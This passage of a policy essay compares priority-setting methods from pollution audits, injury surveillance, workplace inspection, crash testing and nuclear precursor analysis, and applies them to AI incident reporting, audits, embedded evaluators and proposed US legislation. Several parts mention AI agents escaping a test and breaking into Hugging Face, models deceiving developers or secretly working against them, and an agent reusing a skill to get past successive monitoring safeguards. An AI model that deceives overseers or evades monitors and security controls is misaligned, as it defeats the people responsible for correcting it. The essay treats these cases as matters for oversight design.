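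Biased hiring is especially unlikely to produce a visible incident, because an applicant whom a biased tool rejects usually gets the same email as every other rejected applicant. By contrast, someone whose photograph Grok has altered can see the result, and Hugging Face could find the intruders on its servers.

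## Priority-setting methods tested in other fields

If visible incidents are an unreliable guide to harm, an evaluator needs other ways to find out how much harm occurs and where testing would reduce it. Regulators of pollution, consumer products, workplaces, cars and nuclear reactors have faced this problem for decades, and researchers have measured how well some of their methods work.

### Auditors whom the factory can't choose

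Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, which gave the auditor good reason to please the factory. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but a proper one at a textile plant would have cost about $800, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. Their study covered 473 plants, of which they chose about half at random for four changes:

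- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-measured a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant or the auditor.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the re-measurements earned more.

The researchers also had some plants under the old system re-measured and found that the auditors' reports were very inaccurate. Auditors had reported 73 per cent of plants just under the legal limit for particles in smoke and only 7 per cent over it. When re-measured, 19 per cent were just under the limit and 59 per cent were over it.

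Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut that to about 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using better firms.

The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), mostly because waste water was cleaner. But the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all of the reductions. The regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far over the limit, so a plant slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report.

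Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, since an auditor could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked the readings. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, Gujarat adopted random assignment statewide in 2015, and software now picks the auditors.

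Re-measurement could work even better for AI than for factories. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second evaluator can run the same prompts on the same version of a model. Random assignment would be harder because it requires enough competent auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year, while few organisations can test whether a frontier model would help someone build biological weapons.

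The Gujarat experiment made auditors more honest about a fixed list of pollutants, but the researchers did not examine whether the list contained the right ones. The system therefore protects the results of an evaluation better than the priorities behind it. If a compulsory list of AI harms omits discrimination, for example, even an independent, honest auditor will not test for it.

### Counting injuries in hospitals

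The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) uses injury data to help decide which hazards to work on. Its National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects injury records from a sample of about 100 hospital emergency departments, whether or not the injuries get press coverage. Each record names the product involved, and statisticians use the records to estimate national totals. If each record from one hospital represents 80 injuries nationally, 50 ladder accidents recorded there represent 4,000.

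CPSC's *Policy on establishing priorities for Commission action*, which dates from 1977, makes the frequency and severity of injuries two major criteria. Staff must also estimate injuries in areas that NEISS undercounts. The other criteria include:

- how far the product itself causes the injuries, and how many of them the Commission could prevent
- the costs and benefits of acting
- how many people use the product, and how often
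- whether users could foresee the danger
- whether the victims are children, elderly or disabled people

The policy therefore starts from harm but also gives some weight to fairness and control, as Slovic's work on risk would suggest. But it leaves the commissioners a lot of freedom. They set priorities by majority vote, the criteria have no fixed weights or ranking, and the Commission doesn't have to document each criterion extensively before deciding. A commissioner who wanted to favour a particular hazard could probably find a criterion to support it. CPSC also has to follow any contrary instructions from Congress.

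Even so, a critic can compare a decision with the published criteria and the injury figures. Critics of the British decision to drop bias from the AI Security Institute's work had no such criteria or figures to check it against.

AI has no equivalent of NEISS, only collections of incidents that come largely from news reports. A surveillance system would sample the places where harmed people go for help. Emergency departments could record whether a patient who attempted suicide had discussed it with a chatbot, and banks could record whether a fraud involved a cloned voice. Investigators would still have to work out whether the AI system had caused the harm, as the CPSC does with products. The records would also miss victims who don't know that a system harmed them, such as applicants rejected by a biased tool.

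### Inspecting where it prevents the most harm

Even perfect injury figures would show only where harm occurs, and a regulator also needs to know where its work would reduce that harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, has to be selective about inspections. It and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee, according to The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*.

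From 1999 to 2014, OSHA listed workplaces with high reported injury rates for inspection. When a local office couldn't inspect its whole list, a computer randomly chose which workplaces the office would visit. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) compares the workplaces chosen with those passed over, and estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a reduction of 9 per cent.

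They then used machine learning to estimate what OSHA could have achieved with the same number of inspections. Inspecting the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have averted up to twice as many injuries as OSHA actually did. Inspecting the workplaces with the highest predicted number of injuries would have done nearly as well. Either method would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

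The two methods can lead inspectors to different workplaces. Suppose a factory has 40 injuries a year, but its manager ignores inspectors, so a visit would prevent only one. A warehouse has 20 injuries, but its manager would fix the problems an inspector found, so a visit would prevent four. Inspectors would visit the factory if they went by the number of injuries, and the warehouse if they went by the number a visit would prevent.

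In an appendix, Johnson and colleagues report similar gains when their models used only data that OSHA would have had at the time. But they calculated these gains from past inspections, and OSHA has not tested the new methods in a trial.

The effect of the inspections themselves is also uncertain. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that the main analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a 4 per cent fall in injuries at the workplaces OSHA inspected, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The published figure of 9 per cent covers a longer period and a somewhat different sample. The Department of Labor, which OSHA belongs to, found no significant effect in its own evaluation, but it could rule out only reductions of more than about 40 per cent, so an effect of 9 per cent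 is still possible.

The main lesson for AI is to ask how much harm a test would prevent, which the Delphi study's ranking can't show. OSHA would have done almost as well by prioritising predicted injuries as by prioritising preventable ones, which suggests that expected harm can be a good substitute. It would be a poor substitute when the harm is the centralisation of power, because testing a chatbot can do very little to reduce it.

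An institute that can't examine every new model in depth could also copy the lottery, choosing some models at random and then comparing complaints and incidents for those it examined and those it didn't. Over several years, this might show which kinds of testing reduce harm. Using machine learning to set priorities would be less welcome. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge in The Regulatory Review that "black box" predictions raise concerns about transparency and fairness, and a regulator accused of capture would struggle to defend priorities that nobody could explain.

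### Crash tests that insurers pay for

Car insurers pay claims when people crash, so they have a financial reason to want accurate safety tests. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit. According to IIHS's *Membership*, its supporters include more than 100 companies that together account for 94 per cent of the country's private car liability premiums.

Since 1995 the Institute has crashed cars into a barrier that overlaps 40 per cent of the front end. Carmakers improved their designs until nearly every model earned the top rating, "good", and buyers could no longer use the test to see much difference between cars. The Institute's researchers then studied crashes that had seriously injured people in cars rated good. They found that about a quarter were small-overlap crashes, in which only the front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree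 or another vehicle. In these crashes the impact often misses the main structure that absorbs the force.

In 2012 the Institute added a test in which the barrier overlaps 25 per cent of the front end, on the driver's side. Only two of the first eleven cars earned a good rating, one of them the Volvo S60. *Survey of Volvo Dealers about Effects of Small Overlap Frontal Crash Test* (Cicchino, 2012) found that dealers sold 41 per cent more S60s in the week after the announcement than in the week before. That figure overstates the effect, because the week before was slow. Compared with the week before that, sales rose by about 16 per cent. But carmakers clearly responded to the test. By mid-2016, 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

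Some of the improvements did not extend to the passenger's side. For IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good driver's-side ratings. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the RAV4's passenger's side than into its driver's side, and the door opened.

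The carmakers may have acted in good faith. The Institute started with the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger, and it encouraged makers to fix that side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts similar behaviour, because only work on the driver's side improved the score. But more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in frontal crashes in the United States in 2014.

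The engineers repeated the older 40 per cent test on the passenger's side of two of the SUVs, including the RAV4, and found little difference from the driver's side. Other countries run that test on cars with the steering wheel on the right, so a maker that sells worldwide has to strengthen both sides. But no other organisation ran the small-overlap test.

The Institute started rating passenger-side protection in 2017, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Crash Ratings Mid-size Cars* (2017). Gardner Business Media's *IIHS Toughens Small-Overlap Barrier Crash Test* reports that the Institute later made equal protection on both sides a condition of its top award. By 2023, virtually every vehicle it tested earned a good rating on both sides.

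IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) compares the ratings with road deaths. Drivers of vehicles rated good in the driver-side test were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The researchers adjusted for vehicle type and weight and for differences between drivers, but people who choose safer cars may also drive more carefully in ways the data do not capture. Federal records do not identify small overlap crashes, so the figure covers all frontal crashes, and the benefit in small overlap crashes may be larger.

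AI evaluators could use the same method to find gaps in their lists. They would collect serious incidents involving chatbots with top grades and see which kinds of harm kept appearing. A chatbot could earn a high grade on AILuminate's single-reply prompts, for example, and still encourage a lonely user's delusions over several months. If many incidents were like this, the benchmark would need to test long conversations.

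The passenger-side results suggest that AI developers, like carmakers, will fix the narrowest version of a problem that improves their score. An evaluator can make this harder by changing the languages, wording and length of test conversations without notice. Having several evaluators test the same harm in different ways would have a similar effect, as the right-hand-drive tests did for cars.

Insurers would have more reason to fund tests for some AI harms than for others. A company that insures businesses against cyberattacks would gain from good tests of AI's hacking ability. But an insurer loses nothing when a victim can't prove what happened or has no right to compensation, so it would have little reason to pay for tests of disinformation or hidden bias. Insurers can also protect themselves by refusing to cover AI losses at all.

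### Groups that rank risks from the same facts

Crash records could settle which car test to add next because all the harms were crash injuries and deaths, but such records can't show how to compare a death with a loss of privacy. Around 2000, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a way for groups to make such comparisons.

Experts define the risks and write a summary sheet for each one in a standard format. The sheet gives estimated deaths and injuries and how uncertain those estimates are. It also covers the qualities that Slovic found people care about, such as whether those exposed can control the risk and how well scientists understand it. Participants read the sheets and rank the risks alone, then discuss them and agree on a group ranking. They also say how much each quality matters to them, so the researchers can calculate a second ranking from those answers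 and compare the two.

The researchers tested the method on 22 risks to pupils at an invented middle school, including bus accidents, food poisoning and lightning. A study published in 2001 involved 218 professional risk managers. Participants' direct rankings were reasonably consistent with those calculated from their answers. Different groups produced similar rankings, even when they disagreed about which qualities mattered most. Participants were generally satisfied with the process. Consistency and agreement were lower for one set of harder risks.

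Agreement between groups doesn't prove that a ranking is right. Everyone had read the same sheets, so a mistake in one could have misled every group in the same direction. Risk managers are also used to thinking about probabilities, and no participant stood to lose money or funding if a school risk came first.

An AI version would give people a shared set of figures, which the Delphi panel and the public both lacked. Developers, campaigners and people exposed to the harms could then use those figures to rank the harms in separate groups. If the groups still ranked discrimination very differently, officials could say openly whose values they had followed.

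Anyone trying to capture the process would focus on the sheets. A sheet that estimated zero deaths from loss of control would lead to a different ranking from one that estimated a 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths, and evidence can't yet rule out either estimate. The sheets would therefore need to include a wide range of estimates and have several authors with opposing views. Groups agreed less on the harder school risks, which suggests they would also agree less about AI.

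### Harms that have not happened yet

Injury records cover only harms that have already happened. This is a serious objection to using them for AI, where some of the worst possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, have no past cases. An evaluator who weighted harms by recorded injuries would give each of these zero weight until it was too late to prevent.

Workplace safety inspection has the same problem. Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* points out that choosing inspections by injury rate misses firms that under-report and firms whose dangerous conditions have not yet caused grave harm, while sending inspectors to some that are fully compliant. OSHA's 2025 rules partly address this by letting it also select workplaces that report suspiciously few injuries or submit no figures, Claims Journal (2025) reported. This may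 catch firms that hide accidents, but not dangerous firms that have not yet had a serious one.

A separate criterion in the CPSC's policy allows a product that has injured few people to get priority if the best available information gives reason to expect many injuries in future. This prevents an empty injury record from counting as proof of safety, but the policy gives no method for predicting future injuries.

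The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method is to study accident precursors, which are events at power stations that could have damaged a reactor's core if other things had also gone wrong. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread the situation turned off the emergency cooling pumps. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of its power. Eighteen months later a similar sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where the operators had not received the warning from Davis-Besse.

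The Commission began a programme to look for precursors systematically in 1979. For each event, analysts take what went wrong as given and estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. In the simplest case, where the safeguards fail independently, this is:

chance of core damage = chance that safeguard 1 fails × chance that safeguard 2 fails × …

An event counts as a precursor if its estimated chance of leading to core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if that chance is at least one in a thousand. The first study, published in 1982, found 169 precursors among about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. Regulators could therefore learn from many events in a period with only one core meltdown, at Three Mile Island.

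An evaluator could treat the break-in at Hugging Face in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent escapes from a test and two safeguards remain. A monitoring system misses such an escape one time in ten, and the security team fails to stop the agent one time in twenty. The chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5 per cent. The evaluator could compare this figure with those for other near misses and give more weight to the categories of harm where disaster was most likely.

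But the two safeguards may not be independent. If the security team relies on the monitoring system for its alerts, the team will fail whenever the system does, and the chance of disaster rises twentyfold, to 10 per cent. Nuclear engineers also have to allow for shared causes of failure, but an agent adds a risk that pumps and valves don't, because once it has learned to get past one safeguard, it may use the same skill on the next.

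Engineers can also base many of their estimates on years of tests of pumps, valves and generators whose designs rarely change. Even so, an industry body that reviewed the 1982 study thought it greatly overestimated the risk of core damage. AI developers replace their models and safeguards every few months, so estimates of how often a safeguard fails would be much less reliable.

The method also depends on full reporting. American nuclear plants must report certain events to the regulator, while California accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its incidents. If developers report only the incidents that outsiders would discover anyway, a count of precursors will again reflect which incidents were publicized.

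Some disasters may also happen without a recognised near miss beforehand. If a model gave useful help to someone planning a biological attack, there might be no sign of it until the attack. A slow harm such as the centralisation of power may arise from a long series of ordinary business decisions, without any moment when a safeguard fails. Evaluators who want to weight such harms still have to rely on expert judgement and on tests of what a model could do.

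## Safeguards now used or proposed in AI oversight

American nuclear regulators can learn from near misses because power stations must report them. Europe and California now require some AI developers to report serious incidents too, and governments and companies have tried several other checks. Whether a check keeps priorities close to expected harm depends on who picks the harm categories, who pays, who sees the data, whether anyone publishes reasons, and what prompts a revision. The table shows these details for the main arrangements already in use.

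| Safeguard | Who picks the categories | Who pays | Who sees the full data | Published reasons | What prompts revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU incident reports | Legislators | Developers | The AI Office | No routine publication | Periodic review of the code |
| California incident reports | Legislators | Developers and the state | The state's emergency office | Anonymised summaries from 2027 | A new law |
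| Digital Services Act audits | Legislators, then each platform | Platforms | The auditor and the Commission | Audit reports, minus confidential parts | A new audit every year |
| European standards work | The Commission, then committees | Participants, with some EU money | Committee members and official observers | Few | A rejected draft or a formal objection |
| Evaluators inside AI companies | The company and the evaluator | Varies | The evaluator, within agreed limits | The evaluator's report, after redaction | The company's agreement |

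### Reports of serious incidents

Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office. The EU code sets reporting deadlines that run from when the developer learns its model was involved.

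| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Large-scale discrimination can therefore be a reportable incident even though signatories don't have to test for it. If developers reported many such incidents, the AI Office would have figures to support giving discrimination more weight. But developers can report only what they know, and the developer of the model underlying a hiring tool usually doesn't see whom the tool rejects, although the employer does. The Act also requires companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to report incidents, but this requirement will have little effect until the delayed rules on those systems apply.

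California's SB 53 covers fewer kinds of incident. Developers must report within 15 days, according to the California Assembly analysis, but only incidents involving catastrophic harm, injuries after a loss of control or a theft of model weights, or models that deceive their developers in ways that make a catastrophe more likely. Biased lending is not on this list either.

The public will learn little about individual cases. CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain the reports through a public records request, and that even the governor and legislators may get redacted versions. The state's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, but there are no results to judge yet.

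The Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, praises the law for building rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. That is a good principle, but a law that collects reports mainly about catastrophic dangers will produce evidence mainly of those dangers. If California later used the summaries to decide which harms to regulate, its decision would depend largely on which incidents the law had made reportable.

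Developers may also leave incidents out. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a campaign group, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (ARI, 2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, but says California must still ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The nuclear precursor programme is good evidence for compulsory reports, provided that companies report fully.

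### Databases built from the news

Public incident databases avoid the problem of secrecy. Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which a non-profit runs, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both rely heavily on the press, so they inherit its preferences:

entries in the database = number of incidents × share that the press covers

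Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,000 people find sexualised fakes of themselves online and the press covers one case in 50, which adds 40 entries to the database. Suppose also that a biased hiring tool wrongly rejects 20,000 people and the press covers one case in 10,000, which adds two entries. An evaluator who set weights by counting entries would treat the fakes as 20 times as common as the rejections, when they are a tenth as common.

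Researchers could correct the databases' counts if they knew what share of harms the press covers. They might estimate that share by surveying a random sample of people about harms they have suffered. Until then, the databases are better for discovering new kinds of harm than for comparing known ones. Developers cannot keep embarrassing cases out of the databases by calling them confidential, as they can with official reports.

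### Yearly audits under the Digital Services Act

The audits under the Digital Services Act are one of the EU's few attempts at compulsory outside checks on algorithms. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks including illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections and children's wellbeing. They must also pay an outside auditor each year to check whether they have met their duties.

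The law excludes some obvious conflicts of interest. An auditor can't audit a platform to which it sold related services in the previous year, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or take a fee that depends on the result. A platform that rejects one of the auditor's recommendations has to give its reasons in a published report.

But the platform still chooses the auditor, who may want the contract again next year. The Gujarat experiment is direct evidence against this arrangement, though it took place in factories. An auditor can check whether a platform assessed the risks properly, but the auditor starts from the platform's own assessment, and the platform decides which dangers to describe most fully.

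The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act came out in November 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social platform X €120 million under the Act, partly over its paid blue checkmarks and its advertising archive. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, before any audits were published, so the fine doesn't show that the audits work. The Commission could test them better by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of the checks.

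### Support for civil society and the Commission's fallback

The AI Act calls for balanced representation of interests in the committees that write its standards, and EU subsidies help groups with less money take part. The European Ombudsman gave the Commission credit for its efforts to balance representation, but there is little evidence that these efforts change the standards, and most of it comes from participants' own impressions.

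Broader participation can also slow the work. The dispute over whose risks a standard should cover delayed JTC 21 by more than a year, and nobody has to meet the standard while the committee is still debating it. A company that would find a strong standard expensive may gain as much from the delay as from a weaker text.

The Commission can write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something that doesn't fit the request. It can also do so if their standards don't deal sufficiently with fundamental rights, so a weak standard on discrimination could be a reason to act. A company that follows the common specifications gets the same presumption of compliance as one that follows a harmonised standard. The Commission must withdraw its specifications once a suitable harmonised standard covers the same requirements.

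The Commission set a precedent in medicine in 2022, when it adopted common specifications for some high-risk diagnostic tests, including tests for HIV and the coronavirus. Officials can therefore write such specifications, though it is much easier to specify how often a blood test may miss an infection than how much discrimination a hiring tool may cause. The argument for having this power over AI is partly that the threat of its use will discipline the committees. If the Commission did use it, lobbyists would target the Commission instead of the committees, but the officials responsible would at least be publicly accountable.

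### Outside evaluators with inside access

Most third-party evaluators used to test models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because models can do damage while developers are still training or testing them. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, inside a company and with access like an employee's. The break-in at Hugging Face still supports the argument, since the agents attacked during an internal test.

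In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with the White House that included a promise of independent audits. Duball explains in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the agreement keeps American policy self-regulatory. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

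Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic had already given METR access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR worked on its usual terms, with free use of the models but no payment.

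In August, Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, and METR used its access to calculate from the figures there that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. But METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a judgment that an outsider could not have reached from the public report alone.

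Readers still have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may be true, but a company could say the same about almost any evidence of how quickly it is progressing.

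Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that publishing the evidence matters especially now because the study of how humans could lose control of AI is so young. Accountants can check a company's books against settled rules, but there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A verdict without the evidence therefore gives other researchers nothing to check or improve on.

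OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of the employee-level access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
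| METR | Misaligned behaviour in training, and the systems that monitor for it | METR sets its own priorities, but within one large training run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce | Chosen for the same first phase | Works within OpenAI's overall focus on alignment and safeguards |

These agreements also set priorities. OpenAI says the first assessments will focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. METR's work at Anthropic was about AI that speeds up AI research. The evaluators with the best access are therefore studying loss of control and related dangers. Even if their findings are independent, they can't show whether privacy or discrimination deserved more of the evaluators' time. The companies may be right to start there, because outsiders can test a released chatbot for bias but can't watch a model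 during training.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Formal access does little good if employees are afraid to use it. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) links the researchers to the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had brought in METR to examine.

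OpenAI and the fired researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals. According to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but he said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in a letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material outside the company. Balesni thought OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

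OpenAI has not given details, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers may have broken a reasonable rule, since companies have secrets that an evaluator doesn't need. Either way, the researchers feared the episode would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. An employee who doesn't know which conversations with an evaluator are allowed will probably say less.

The terms Apollo accepted five weeks later show how much can depend on such conversations. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This protection is useful, but it applies only after an employee has told Apollo something.

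Written access terms could reduce the problem by listing what employees may tell an evaluator, forbidding punishment of employees who stay within that list, and naming an outsider to settle disputes. This proposal rests on argument alone, because nobody has compared what employees disclose under clear terms with what they disclose under vague ones.

### Audit boards and licensed verifiers

A private agreement also lets the company replace an evaluator it dislikes. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks similar ties would disqualify an accountant. These ties are a concern because, in Kwak's account, shared social circles are one of the conditions for cultural capture. However,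 METR published a conclusion that was awkward for Anthropic.

One proposed safeguard is a permanent board that oversees evaluators. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues argue that fixed auditing standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and competing standards would let companies pick the most convenient. Their proposed board would keep revising audit methods and consult affected groups as well as engineers. They draw comparisons with accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, which make the idea plausible but don't show that a board would weigh AI harms better. A board that listened mainly to developers could weigh those harms worse, and with more authority.

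*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out a plan from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit, for what auditors might do. Auditors would examine a developer's security and decisions as well as its models, including models that only employees use. The paper recommends its lightest level of audit for all frontier developers now, and the next level soon for the most advanced. Higher levels give more confidence but require the company to share more secrets. The plan gives more detail on how to check a company's claims than on who should set priorities among different kinds of harm.

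Another proposal is for the government to license private verifiers to test models. Similarly, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have each frontier developer engage at least one qualified evaluator, while governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. Competition between verifiers could bring in expertise that a government can't afford to hire. If developers pick and pay the verifiers, though, they will also compete for the developers' approval. Adding random assignment and a common fund would give the proposal some experimental support, because both were part of the package that worked in Gujarat.

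*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) questions whether a market of private assessors is needed. It says that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. But a government tester needs enough staff to keep up, particularly if a developer may release its model when the tester misses a deadline.

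### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress disagree on this question. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals, none of which is law.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
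| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, with power to block a release |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Revised bill | Introduced | Discussion draft |

All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to stop dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take effect after 18 months.

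In September, ARI and other campaign groups asked the Senate for mandatory audits and government-set safety standards, arguing that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). These measures would make it harder for developers to choose which harms count, but would give more power to whoever runs the government. The White House has already changed the priorities of federal testers, and it could do the same to a Commerce Department regulator unless the law required the regulator to publish its criteria and its reasons for changing them.

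### Amodei's plan and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also asked for laws. In June, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for risks from cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the whole frontier. Under it, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to build the next one.

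David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg*, an Axios article of December 2026. The charge has a reasonable theory behind it, which is that a fixed cost is a heavier burden on smaller companies. If a team of embedded evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10 per cent for one that earns $200 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

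Other critics suspect Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a leaked draft bill that the company circulated to lawmakers in October. Hashim judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Both criticisms could be right, because a company could favour rules that are expensive enough to hold back small rivals but too weak to stop its own products.

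Sacks's charge is premature by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Congress has not passed Amodei's plan, so no public decision has moved in Anthropic's favour. The bills under consideration in December were also stricter in important ways than the leaked draft. If Congress later passes a law, a critic could look for duties that only the largest developers can afford, and for evidence that Anthropic's lobbying put them there. The critic should also check which harms the law covers. The four areas Amodei named in June resemble the EU code's compulsory risks and leave out discrimination and privacy, which can be expensive to regulate, judging by California's cost estimate.

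### Leaks, and capture of the new bodies

Evaluators with more access hold more confidential information. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public AI models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data, but failed. METR believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive and describes both incidents as near misses. It now works with Anthropic and OpenAI, so a successful attack could expose confidential information from two competitors. Examining the data on a developer's own computers would lower that risk but make the evaluator more dependent on the developer.

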